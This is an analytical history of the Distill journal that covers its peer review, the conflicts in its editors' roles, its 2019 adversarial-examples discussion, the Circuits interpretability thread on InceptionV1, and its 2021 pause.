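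Olah also said that a huge amount of the editors' time had gone into other things, which limits how much time a model can save by writing code. Suppose an author spends 100 hours on an article, 40 of them on programming, and a model cuts those 40 to 5. The author still has 65 hours of work. An editor who spends 50 hours on the structure, wording and choice of diagrams saves very little, and editors' time was especially scarce at Distill. Oderinwale proposed saving labor in a different way, by building explanations from parts that other authors could reuse. People would not have to design every diagram from scratch, but someone would still have to decide which diagram a new idea needs.

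Faster programming can also create a problem. In *What should we build?*, Wattenberger writes that a team with many AI agents can change its code faster than it can think about what to change, and that people then lose their mental map of what they are building. That map is a large part of the point of an explanatory article. Goh found the gap in his thinking while he was turning his ideas into a program. An author who gets a finished diagram from a model in ten minutes can try many more ideas than Goh could, but will have to look for such gaps deliberately.

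## How articles were reviewed, and the editors' conflicting roles

A Distill editor could spend dozens of hours improving an author's article and also have to accept or reject it. Distill had a clear review process on paper, and most of its problems came from this overlap in roles.

### The three stages of review

An editor first checked whether a submission looked like a fit for the journal, to avoid reviewing articles that had no real chance. This took about one to four weeks. If the article passed, outside reviewers assessed it over about one to three months. Distill warned that these times varied a lot with how quickly authors responded. The number of reviewers wasn't fixed, because the editor chose them to cover the kinds of expertise an article needed.

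The last stage began after publication and had no end date. Any reader could report a problem as a GitHub issue, an entry in the discussion list attached to a repository. If an author ignored a serious issue, the journal could display it in the margin of the article.

Reviewers also wrote their reports as GitHub issues, which became public with the rest of the repository when the article was published. If Distill rejected an article, the author decided whether anyone else would see the reviews. So outsiders can study how accepted articles improved, but they can't tell how often the journal rejected articles or whether it had good reasons.

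Editorials, commentary and invited pieces could skip peer review, as long as the journal marked them clearly.

### What the reviewers scored

Distill required articles to advance the research community's dialogue, communicate outstandingly well and show scientific integrity. It turned these three criteria into a worksheet for outside reviewers, with eleven scores, each from 1 to 5. Authors could also use the worksheet to check their own drafts.

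Only one of the eleven covers the significance of the contribution. Reviewers were to weigh significance against the article's length, so a short piece on a narrow but useful point could do well. They could also count a better explanation or a new tool for thinking as a research contribution, in line with the journal's purpose.

Five scores for communication cover the article's structure, writing, and diagram style, how much the diagrams help people think, and how readable the article is for such a difficult topic. The other five, for integrity, cover how well the article supports its claims, whether it examines its limitations, how easily someone could replicate the results, whether it cites relevant work, and how honest it is overall. For replication, reviewers could give credit for notebooks and interactive diagrams as well as open code.

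The worksheet has no formula for combining the scores and no place to recommend acceptance, so it left a lot to the editor's judgment. It was also a little unfinished, because the score for diagram style refers to a style guide that was still "forthcoming" when the editors froze the worksheet at version 0.3.

### The mentorship policy and its removal in 2018

When Distill launched in March 2017, Nielsen wrote that Carter and Olah were committed to helping authors with both their explanations and their visuals. The original review policy made extensive help part of the process, so a researcher with good ideas and weak diagrams could submit an article and expect an editor to work on it with them.

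In August 2018 Distill reported that this had left editors overworked and in "paralyzing dual roles" as mentors and judges. As a result, some authors received slow and indecisive reviews.

An editor who has put 40 hours into a draft would be reluctant to reject it, because that would waste the editor's work as well as the author's. Accepting an article that still falls short would lower the journal's standards. The editor can put off the decision by asking for another round of improvements, and there is nearly always something left to improve. An author would find it hard to turn down advice from the person who will decide whether to publish the article, and could easily assume that following it will lead to acceptance. The editors later said that both mentors and mentees had found the arrangement difficult.

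The 2018 reform removed the mentorship policy. From then on, Distill considered only complete articles and judged them as they stood. The editors also set out a procedure for choosing acting editors and planned to look for ways to help authors that would scale better than individual mentoring. They said they could still adapt the more formal process for unusual submissions. Articles already under review stayed under the old policy by default.

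In practice, the editors kept mentoring authors. Greydanus praised their teaching in January 2020, although he may have submitted his article before the change. Stronger evidence comes from July 2021, when Distill described feedback and mentorship, though reduced, as its largest function behind the scenes. The editors had stopped promising help but had not lowered their standard, which few authors could meet alone.

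The reform may even have made the help less useful. In 2021 the editors complained that their advice often came too late, because the article's foundation was already set. A journal that considers only complete articles will usually have this problem, unless authors get in touch before they submit. A mentor would ideally take on a few people with similar interests early in their projects, but the editors had little control over whom they helped, because they worked with whoever submitted.

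### When an editor's help amounted to authorship

Another conflict arose when an editor contributed so much to an article that they had arguably become an author. According to the 2021 announcement, this was common when editors were deeply engaged, especially if they got involved early, and authors sometimes offered to add the editor as an author.

The editors could see the appeal of co-authorship, which would have rewarded them for spending tens of hours on another person's article. But an author can't independently judge their own paper, so a different editor would have had to take over. Accepting would also have added to the number of articles by the journal's own editors, which critics such as Anderson were already counting. An editor who declined the offer avoided both problems, but got little credit and left readers with a less accurate idea of who had made the article.

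Goh is the only named author of two short pieces from August 2019 to which Shan Carter also contributed (Goh, 2019). *Robust Feature Leakage* credits Carter in its acknowledgments with starting the project, and *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* credits Carter with a design overhaul. In many research groups, starting a project would be enough to make someone a co-author. Counts of editor articles rely on bylines, so they probably understate how much of Distill its founders shaped.

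### Acting editors and the appearance of favoritism

An outside researcher took over as acting editor for the editors' own papers and for any others they could not be objective about. The journal recorded the acting editor's name in the review log, which became public if the article was published. Editors also had to disclose earlier relationships with authors, since the journal regarded such relationships as inevitable in a small field.

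Under the 2018 policy, the editors chose acting editors themselves instead of going through the steering committee. This was more convenient but less independent, because a conflicted editor's own colleagues now picked the acting editor. Sometimes every editor might have had a conflict. Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan, for instance, all co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. If they had submitted it a year later, when all three were editors, all of them would have had to step aside.

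An acting editor could still make a fair decision, and there is no evidence that any of them made an unfair one. But the rule could not make the editors' own articles look fair to readers who knew they ran the journal. The editors admitted that publishing their own work might seem dubious even when somebody at arm's length had made the decision.

The editors held back several of their own articles because of how publishing them would look. This undercut the purpose of having acting editors, which was to allow such articles to be judged on their merits. Nobody has published a list of these articles, so it is impossible to say how much readers lost.

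In 2018 the editors favored growing the team, which would make it easier to find an editor without a conflict. But the people best suited to the job had often already written for Distill. When the journal invited some of them to join, their earlier articles began to look like articles by editors, and their future ones needed an acting editor.

### The dual-submission rule

Publishing work elsewhere could keep it out of Distill. The journal considered an article only if it differed substantially from anything formally published, and it was cautious about work that had appeared informally. Adding better diagrams to a published conference paper would not have been enough, and even posting a preprint on arXiv carried some risk.

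The editors pointed out that rules against publishing the same work twice are normal in academia. They also worried that Distill articles would be taken for companion blog posts.

The rule was hard on authors in a field that relied so heavily on arXiv. An author who saved the work for Distill had to finish the article and wait for review, and other groups might publish something similar in the meantime. In 2018 the editors worried that their expectations encouraged people to hold back early results. They considered changes but made none at the time.

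Authors who also needed a conference publication for their careers had to write a second, substantially different paper, which was close to the "proxy paper" that Distill's founders had wanted to abolish. Authors whose departments took Distill seriously could skip the second paper, but those who most needed the journal's help were in departments that didn't take it seriously. It is unknown how many people the rule discouraged.

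### The 2019 discussion of adversarial examples

In 2019 Distill tried a form of review that suited a paper already on arXiv. Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT had released the paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, on 6 May. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photo, that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model get it wrong. Many researchers thought of these mistakes as bugs that would disappear as models improved.

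Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations often change real patterns in a photo, which people can't see but which help to predict what is in the picture. They called these patterns non-robust features. A model learns to use them, and an attacker can then reverse them with a tiny change to the photo.

In the main experiment, the team altered each photo in a training set so that an existing classifier mistook it for the next of ten categories, then labeled it as that category. To a person, every label looked wrong. A new classifier trained on nothing but these photos classified about 44% of normal test photos correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

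*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presented six comments by six researchers, along with the original authors' replies. It appeared on 6 August, three months after the paper it discussed. Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on his blog, had suggested a discussion article to Distill, and Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized it. They invited some researchers who were already investigating the paper's results and others who were experts in the subject.

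Goh, then at OpenAI, and Preetum Nakkiran, of OpenAI and Harvard, had both been skeptical, but each independently rebuilt the main experiment and found that it worked. They then looked for cases where the explanation failed.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed alterations to fool one classifier while ten others still assigned the correct category. If the standard alterations work by changing real patterns in the data, these should leave those patterns intact.

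| Result | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the classifier they targeted | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained classifier in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on normal photos after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's alterations fooled their target almost every time but hardly ever worked on another model, and a new classifier trained on them could not recognize normal photos. This showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs. In another test, Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some of the labels deliberately wrong. A simple rule could have told them apart even after very large alterations, but the network memorized the wrong labels, and tiny changes could then fool it.

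The original authors accepted this. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explained that they had not meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing the bugs would not get rid of all adversarial examples. They promised to say so in the paper and to make clear that they did not blame the dataset alone.

Goh tested whether the altered photos might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In a version of the experiment with random wrong labels, a simple classifier limited to ten robust features scored 23.5% on normal photos, so such traces accounted for some of the paper's result. In the main experiment it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that the main result was better supported. The authors replied that they had designed the main experiment partly to rule out this problem.

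**A gap in the definition.** Goh's other comment was mathematical. Ilyas and colleagues measured a feature by how well it still predicts the label when an attacker makes the worst possible change of a given size, ε. For a simple linear feature, Goh showed that this comes to

robust usefulness = correlation with the label − ε × fragility

Mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one produces a feature that is fragile but still somewhat correlated with the label. This mixture can count as a useful non-robust feature even though its useful part is robust. The authors agreed that their definition allowed this but said their experiment did not, because a classifier trained on such mixtures would have learned to attach the useful part to the wrong label and then failed on normal photos.

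In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the alterations were needed. Wallace briefly trained a classifier, ran it on 50,000 unaltered photos and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new classifier trained only on these scored 49.7% on the normal test. Wallace argued that the wrong labels still carry information about the model that produced them, so the new model partly copies the old one.

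The authors thought this supported their view, since a copy can only be useful if the original had learned useful features. They also answered Wallace's comment with Nakkiran's, whose photos had labels that matched a model's output, yet training on them did not recover the model. An author can also connect separate, private reviews in this way, but here the reviewers and everyone else could check the connection.

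Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, studied programs that redraw a photo in the style of a painting. These worked well with a network called VGG but poorly with a newer one, ResNet. When Nakano used a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, the pictures improved dramatically. This didn't explain why VGG worked well, since it is not especially robust overall. The original authors ran new experiments in reply and found that VGG's first few layers, which matter most for style, were almost as robust as those of the resistant ResNet.

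Justin Gilmer of Google Brain and Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley argued that the field focused too narrowly on tiny, deliberate alterations. They saw non-robust features as one case of the familiar problem of models relying on superficial patterns that may not hold elsewhere. The authors agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes.

### Why reviewers put in more effort

Some respondents spent weeks on replications and new experiments, and some changed their minds more than once. Distill's editors contrasted this with the common worry that peer review in machine learning is not thorough enough. In 2021 they wrote that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" if they believe a paper matters to the community and expect others to see their review as a scientific contribution.

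The format met that second condition by giving each comment its own author line and DOI, so a researcher could list it as a publication, which is not usually possible with a review. But the paper was also already famous, several people were working on it before Distill contacted them, and its authors had released their code, models and data. Most submissions have none of these advantages. The editors' comparison was an impression from one discussion, and it doesn't show that credit alone would make people review an ordinary paper this carefully.

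The format also made the editors' job easier. Olah edited the whole discussion, and Nakkiran thanks him for motivating the work and commenting on an early draft. In a normal review, that much involvement would have raised the question of who should make the decision. Here the paper was already public, and nobody at Distill had to accept or reject it.

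## The Circuits thread, 2020 to 2021

In March 2020 Distill opened its first "thread", a growing collection of short articles on one narrow topic with a public chat channel. The topic was circuits in InceptionV1, a vision model from 2014 that sorts photos into categories. Nine articles appeared over the next thirteen months, and one team at OpenAI did almost all the work. Many researchers now treat the articles as the start of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn a trained network back into algorithms that people can follow.

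### A format for small results

A typical machine learning paper presents a new method and compares it with older ones on standard tests. Circuits researchers had a different kind of result, such as an explanation of how ten neurons detect curves, and worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper. They had expected to spend a week on those neurons, but the work took months, and by the end they thought a complete account would fill a book.

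It was also unclear how to judge such a paper. Olah and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers with a background in deep learning tended to want benchmarks, while those who had studied how people use computers preferred user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed a third standard, taken from natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a particular network. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

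They also admitted that people in the field worried about looking too qualitative. They answered that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too, and that scientists had neglected the microscope for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings. The comparison is encouraging but selective, since many careful drawings have led nowhere.

Distill invited short articles for the thread on single features or circuits, along with critical comments from experts in neighboring fields. Anyone could join the #circuits chat channel on Distill's Slack to suggest an article or ask for a small project to start on. The thread's earlier authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill told readers to treat everything in the thread as early-stage, exploratory research.

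The editors described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays, and said it might turn out to be terrible. They planned to try two threads before deciding. The other thread was about self-organizing systems, in which many simple parts produce a pattern by following local rules.

Both of Distill's founders were on the OpenAI team that wrote the first circuits articles. Under the thread's rules, that team, rather than an acting editor, decided which later articles to accept, including its own.

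### The nine articles

Four of the articles appeared in 2020 and the other five between 27 January and 8 April 2021. In order of publication, they are:

1. *Zoom In*: an introductory essay with three broad claims about neural networks.
2. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*: a catalog of the 1,056 neurons in the model's first five layers, sorted into families.
3. *Curve Detectors*: a close study of what ten curve-detecting neurons respond to.
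4. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020): many neurons are rotated, resized or recolored copies of one another, with matching weights.
5. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021): fifteen neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other.
6. *Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021): how the weights produce the curve detectors, with a copy built by hand.
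7. *Visualizing Weights*, by Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021): the team's methods for making weights readable.
8. *Branch Specialization*, by Voss and colleagues (2021): when a layer is split into separate branches, related neurons gather in the same branch.
9. *Weight Banding*, by Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021): why the weights in the last layer of many vision models form horizontal stripes.

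The high-low frequency detectors matter because nobody had expected them. Some people worried that circuits research might only find features researchers could already imagine. Researchers found these neurons during a systematic search and worked out their purpose afterwards. The neurons help the model find the edges of objects, especially in photos where the background is out of focus.

*Weight Banding* is the closest of the nine to a conventional experiment. Petrov and colleagues first took the stripes for a bug. They then trained a model on photos rotated by 90 degrees, and the stripes rotated too, so the photos had to be part of the cause. They also suspected global average pooling, a step that averages each feature over the whole image and so discards its position. The stripes could be a way to keep some information about height before pooling. Removing the step got rid of the stripes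 in two well-known models, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in a third, VGG19. The team drew no practical advice from this, and they regarded the small scale of circuits research as one of its main limitations.

The evidence for branch specialization comes mostly from counting neurons. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related neurons sit in a branch that holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were placed at random, the probability of this would be below 1 in 10²⁰. Voss and colleagues noted that the branch also takes in a larger area of the image than its neighbors, which might suit curves. They doubted that this fully explained the pattern, because the equivalent branch one layer earlier specializes in color instead.

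### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* is based on three claims that Olah and colleagues called speculative. They modeled these on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's last claim was badly wrong, but they argued that a strong statement can be worth making even if it turns out to be wrong.

Olah and colleagues claimed that features, which can be single neurons or weighted combinations of neurons, are the basic units of neural networks and can be rigorously studied and understood.

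The idea that features correspond to single neurons or combinations of neurons has held up better for combinations. "Zoom In", published in 2020, treated polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as a major obstacle. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. "Zoom In" also introduced the name "superposition" for the spreading of one feature over several neurons. InceptionV1's car feature has its own neuron in one layer, but in the next layer it is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network can still distinguish the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

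Researchers now often look for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a layer's activity into many parts, only a few of them active at a time. Using them on the early layers of InceptionV1, researchers found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set and separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders have mainly proved useful for language models and are harder to adapt to data with symmetries, such as scientific images. They got more useful features by building the symmetries into the autoencoder.

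**Circuits.** The essay also claimed that people can understand circuits just as rigorously. Other researchers then tried to automate the work of tracing circuits. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) calls the thread a "promising template" for interpreting vision models. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses two scores to find connected neurons that together represent a concept, so researchers don't have to trace them by hand.

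A few circuits in language models are now understood well enough to serve as tests for new tools. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* checks a 2025 method against the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to judge whether one number is greater than another. But explaining a chosen circuit is still much easier than explaining a whole network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so neurons quite well, and said that nobody at the time fully understood any non-trivial network.

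The boldest claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features recur in several vision models, and did not know whether these were typical.

Schubert and colleagues added a better-documented case. They found high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the models whose weights they checked, the detectors were also built the same way, from one component for fine detail and one for smoothness. This is good evidence that one early feature recurs across image models, but it doesn't show whether more abstract features do, or whether features recur in models that do something other than recognize photos.

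*Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) describes earlier observations of branch specialization as "qualitative by nature" and methodically analyzes how training produces it.

If universality were false, circuits research could continue, but it would be less valuable. Olah and colleagues hoped for something like a periodic table of visual features, but without universality, researchers would have to start again with each important model and hope that companies didn't replace it every year.

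### Ten neurons that detect curves

The curve detectors are the thread's most complete example. These ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 each respond to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team chose them partly because they fell between edge detectors, which most researchers accepted, and reported neurons for ears or faces, which many doubted. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw in large numbers for experiments.

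Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that the neurons really detect curves:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and changes the image to strengthen the neuron's response | The image turns into a curve |
| Photos from the training data | The photos with the strongest responses contain curves at the expected angle |
| Artificial drawings | The neuron responds to curves near its own angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
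| Rotated photos | As a photo turns, one detector's response fades and the next one's rises |
| Weights from earlier neurons | The weights spell out a way of detecting curves |
| Weights to later neurons | Neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the detectors as expected |
| A copy built by hand | Weights set by a person reproduce much of the behavior |

No single test would have been enough. Many of the photos that produced the strongest responses showed clocks, so the photos alone could have meant that the neuron was a clock detector. The drawings contained no clocks, yet the neuron responded to them very strongly, in some cases 24 standard deviations above its average. Feature visualization shows what causes a response, because the program adds only what strengthens it. But it finds extreme cases, and a neuron might behave differently at ordinary levels of response.

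To check those levels, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. The neuron's strong responses were almost all to curves. Its weak responses were harder to interpret, and they matter because the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually only slightly. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

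The team attributed much of the remainder to labeling mistakes and noisy images. A visualization of what had triggered the neuron gives this some support, since it revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had placed in other categories. Still, the team was using one of its own methods to explain away a result that looked unfavorable. Olah and colleagues concluded that any other cause of a response must be rare or weak, which seems fair, but they did not rule one out.

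The drawings also exposed a weakness in the detectors, since barely visible changes to a curve's angle or bend could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations.

**How the weights build a detector.** The layer before the curve detectors already contains cruder neurons that respond to curves. A later detector receives input from a grid of 5 by 5 positions in that layer, so its connection to any one type of earlier neuron consists of 25 weights. Its response is

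response = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*) · *r*ᵢ(*p*))

where *r*ᵢ(*p*) is the response of earlier neuron *i* at position *p*, *w*ᵢ(*p*) is the weight on it, *b* is a constant, and the sum runs over all earlier neurons and positions.

If the earlier neuron detects curves at the same angle as the later one, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The weights around them are zero or slightly negative. If the earlier neuron detects curves at the opposite angle, the weights along the same path are negative.

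Suppose, for example, that five positions lie along the path, each with a weight of 1 for a matching piece of curve and −1 for an opposite one, and that *b* is zero. Five matching pieces give a response of 5, while three matching and two opposite pieces give 1. Five opposite pieces give −5, which the formula turns into 0. The neuron therefore responds strongly only when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one.

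All ten detectors work in much the same way, with the pattern of weights rotated to suit each angle. Olah and colleagues compared this to finding the same function repeated throughout a computer program, which a reader only has to understand once. They also predicted that a model with this rotation built in would learn families of neurons they knew from InceptionV1. They trained a new model in which half the neurons were forced to come in 16 rotated copies, and it learned detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur. This supported the prediction, which could have failed, although the new model was very bad at classifying photos because nobody had tuned it.

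To make the diagrams of weights, the team took a shortcut. InceptionV1 connects these layers in two steps, and they multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring what the network does in between. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues show how this kind of shortcut can mislead. Some boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to smooth texture in either direction. Multiplying the weights over two layers makes the two effects cancel, so a strong connection seems to disappear.

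The team tested its explanation of the curve detectors by building a copy by hand, which ought to fail if the team had misread the weights. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. The copy has about 50,000 weights, which came from the team's understanding of the algorithm and were not copied from the trained model. Its first neurons detect edges, later ones combine these into lines and small curves, and the last ones combine those into full curve detectors.

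Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks drawn curves with a range of angles and radii, and found that the artificial neurons responded approximately as the originals did. This is the strongest of the seven pieces of evidence, because it is hard to build a working detector from a wrong explanation. However, the copy did not handle colors and textures as well as InceptionV1 does, and the published comparison used drawings, which are easier than photos. The trained detectors also have many small weights that the team could not explain. The copy works without them, which suggests that they aren't needed to detect a clean curve, but they may help the original work on photos.

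### What readers could inspect

In the overview of early vision, readers could click on any of the 1,056 neurons to see the weights of its 50 strongest connections to the layer before and its 50 strongest to the layer after. The team offered the full set partly for readers who suspected cherry-picking. It also released data files showing how it had sorted the neurons into families.

These diagrams showed neurons as small pictures made by feature visualization. Voss and colleagues compared the pictures to variable names in a program, because a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409". Like a variable name, a picture can mislead, particularly for a neuron with several meanings.

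Other articles let readers examine the evidence in different ways. In the study of curve detectors, readers could switch between photos and a visualization of the parts that triggered the neuron. They could also compare how different detectors responded to drawings that changed gradually from angles to curves. An appendix to *Weight Banding* covered the experiments in which the stripes persisted and those in which they vanished.

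These features suited circuits research better than most topics, because the main objection to it was that researchers might see patterns that weren't there. A skeptical reader could look at neurons the authors had not discussed, but still depended on their choice of model and their method of visualizing neurons.

### Who took part

The thread's citation lists nine authors. Seven were at OpenAI when they joined the thread, although one of them, Ludwig Schubert, no longer listed an employer by December 2020. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, did not lead any articles, but they co-authored *Visualizing Weights* and wrote a version of its code in PyTorch, a programming library.

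By mid-2020 the Slack channel had more than 300 members, according to Olah, but only about 20 were active. Around ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects, and several drafts remained unpublished. Membership had passed 600 by January 2021. Olah and colleagues had singled out one participant, Stefan Sietzen, whose work they looked forward to seeing in the thread, but he wrote none of its nine articles.

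The OpenAI team did not finish its own plans either. The last of its three planned articles on curve detectors, which would have compared different models and provided useful evidence on universality, never appeared in the thread. Neither did the detailed study it had promised of how InceptionV1 recognizes dogs' heads, which was to include experiments that edited the weights. Olah mentions one such experiment in his talk, in which removing a neuron for right-facing heads and necks made the model misclassify animals that faced right.

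None of the nine articles names an outside reviewer or an acting editor. They thank people for comments on drafts, some of which shaped the work. In 2019, the vision scientist Brian Wandell had pressed the team to measure how neurons respond as an image gradually changes, and to study neurons in families. Both approaches became central to the work on curves. Brice Ménard encouraged the team to look for larger structures, which led to *Branch Specialization*. However, readers can't see what the critics said or which objections the authors rejected.

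The promised expert commentary consisted of one signed comment. The thread's page has a heading for articles and comments, but lists only the nine articles. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the comment, which appears inside *Branch Specialization* and has no DOI of its own. They were struck that branches specialized without any instructions to do so, since many neuroscientists would expect each area of the brain's cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. They also suggested disabling units in a network to imitate diseases such as Alzheimer's. The comment is thoughtful but friendly, and Nolan had already commented on a draft of the article. Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples had drawn much tougher criticism.

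Some public debate took place on the forum LessWrong, where one person discussing the essay by Olah and colleagues imagined rebuilding a network from only the 95% of it that people understood, which would give a completely transparent program. The commenter asked how much worse this program would perform than the original network, and thought a large drop would count significantly against the idea.

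## Why the editors paused the journal in July 2021

By the summer of 2021, Distill's editors believed that most of the journal's value came from things that did not need a journal. In an editorial on 2 July, they announced a one-year break and warned that they might extend it indefinitely. Olah drafted the editorial with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. Cammarata was the first author of the Circuits thread, and Greydanus had written his article on value learning with Olah. Shan Carter, the other founder, did not help draft the editorial.

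The journal stopped taking new submissions. Authors with papers under review could still publish them, the two existing threads could grow, and the editors might still publish commentary in a few cases. They suggested that other authors use Distill's free template to publish articles on their own websites, or submit them to VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization.

Distill published two articles after the announcement, both about neural networks that work on graphs, which are data about things and the links between them. It has published nothing since September 2021, and the editors have not written a second editorial explaining why the one-year hiatus became permanent. The journal's front page now describes it in the past tense. The editors may have expected the closure from the start, because in their acknowledgments they thanked people for advice on how to wind Distill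 down and wrote that they had struggled with the decision for several years.

The editors gave six main reasons, based almost entirely on their own experience. The only figure they gave about running the journal was the 50 or more hours that editors had spent helping with some early articles. They did not report how many articles they received or rejected, or name any committee that had counted or ignored a Distill publication.

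### Whether the journal's name helped authors

The founders had expected hiring and promotion committees to take unusual work more seriously once a journal had accepted it. By 2021 the editors thought a journal's acceptance made little difference at most institutions, because the more liberal ones took a good article seriously wherever it appeared and the more conservative ones dismissed it even in Distill. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said that a journal mattered only to the few institutions in between.

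Whether the founders' original plan made sense depended on how many departments count unusual work only if a journal has accepted it. Suppose that out of 100 departments, 45 judge such work on its merits, 45 ignore it, and ten are in this middle group. Distill could then help an author at only those ten. If the middle group had 40 departments, the plan would have been a good bet. The editors had only an impression of the group's size. They were well placed to hear from authors, but committees rarely explain their decisions to a candidate's publisher.

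Olah's career is some evidence that outside approval can matter. As a teenager he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on his own projects instead of going to university. He thought the money was less valuable than the endorsement, because the adults around him supported his plans only after somebody else had approved of them. Such approval probably works only when people already respect whoever gives it, and a young journal that published about six articles a year had had little time to earn that respect.

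In August 2018, Distill's editors still believed that the journal served researchers mainly by making non-traditional work legitimate and by showing what was possible. Three years later, they still believed it showed what was possible, but no longer believed it made non-traditional work legitimate. They did not mention a particular event that changed their minds.

Oderinwale still sees career incentives as a central problem. Academics are often too busy for work that does not advance their careers, so unless institutions change what they reward, projects like Distill will mostly attract people outside universities. Oderinwale suggests, among other changes, adjusting citation counts for the type of publication, so that a committee does not compare an explanation directly with a paper on a new method. This is consistent with the editors' pessimism, since institutions would have to change their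 own rules and not just wait for a new journal.

### Effort and rare skills

The editors also doubted that more credit would have produced many more articles. They thought the main obstacles were the work involved and the need for both scientific and design skills. Olah gave the example of a tutorial that counts as much as a typical paper but takes five times the effort, so its author gets a fifth as much credit per hour. Under Greydanus's lower estimate of twice the time, the author gets half as much. In either case, someone guided only by career would still write ordinary papers.

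Olah said that the people who made such articles anyway did so because they felt strongly that they had to, or were very excited about it. A little credit might matter to these people, because a researcher who already wants to write an explanation only needs to know that it won't set their career back too much. In 2017 the founders thought there were plenty of such researchers, and the editorial does not explain what happened to them.

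Authors and editors agree that articles took a lot of work, but it is harder to tell whether this was the main limit on how many Distill published. The journal published 30 items in five years, leaving out its two editorials and counting each thread once. That could mean that few people were able to write for it, or that it turned many of them away. On its page for authors, Distill warned that its standards forced it to reject many articles, including good ones that other journals might take. The number of submissions would help settle the question, but the editors never released it.

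### What Distill had been good for

The editors remained proud of the journal and listed four ways it had made an impact. It had provided mentorship to authors and potential authors, and a template that many people used for articles published elsewhere. People involved in Distill had produced excellent articles of their own. The journal had also given authors encouragement and a community.

An organization could do all of this without accepting or rejecting anything, and the editors thought that Distill's rules as a journal made it harder. Editors who mentored authors also had to judge them, and some readers saw it as corrupt when editors published their own work. This is one of the editors' better supported arguments, because they had dealt with these conflicts themselves. Olah admitted in the interview that he had not appreciated how political running a journal could get.

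He also mentioned a benefit missing from the list of four. Distill had given its editors a little credibility, which helped them organize experiments such as the 2019 discussion of adversarial examples. Olah recalled that people spent months on what were effectively reviews. Fewer people would probably have done so for a personal blog, where their comments would not have counted as publications. The editors listed this discussion among Distill's achievements in the first paragraph of the editorial, so their claim that Distill's value did not come from being a journal is too strong.

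Other rules might also have worked. One group could have mentored authors, becoming co-authors where they had earned it, while a second group made the editorial decisions. That would have removed the worst of the conflict between the two roles but required more people, and few researchers had the right interests. The editors' argument is therefore strongest against a journal where the same few volunteers mentor authors, write papers and decide what to publish.

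### The case for self-publication

For most articles, the editors recommended self-publication, on a separate website for each article or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv", a preprint server for web articles. Self-publication is fast, and authors can choose any format without fitting a journal's scope. The editors pointed to physics, where researchers in many areas already publish mainly by posting papers on arXiv.

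The editors also thought that informal review had better incentives. In a journal's review process, the authors have the most at stake but little control. The editor and reviewers are less hurried than the authors, and the reviewers often have too many papers to read. Authors who ask colleagues for comments can organize the review themselves, and the colleagues can concentrate on helping someone they know instead of deciding whether to accept a paper.

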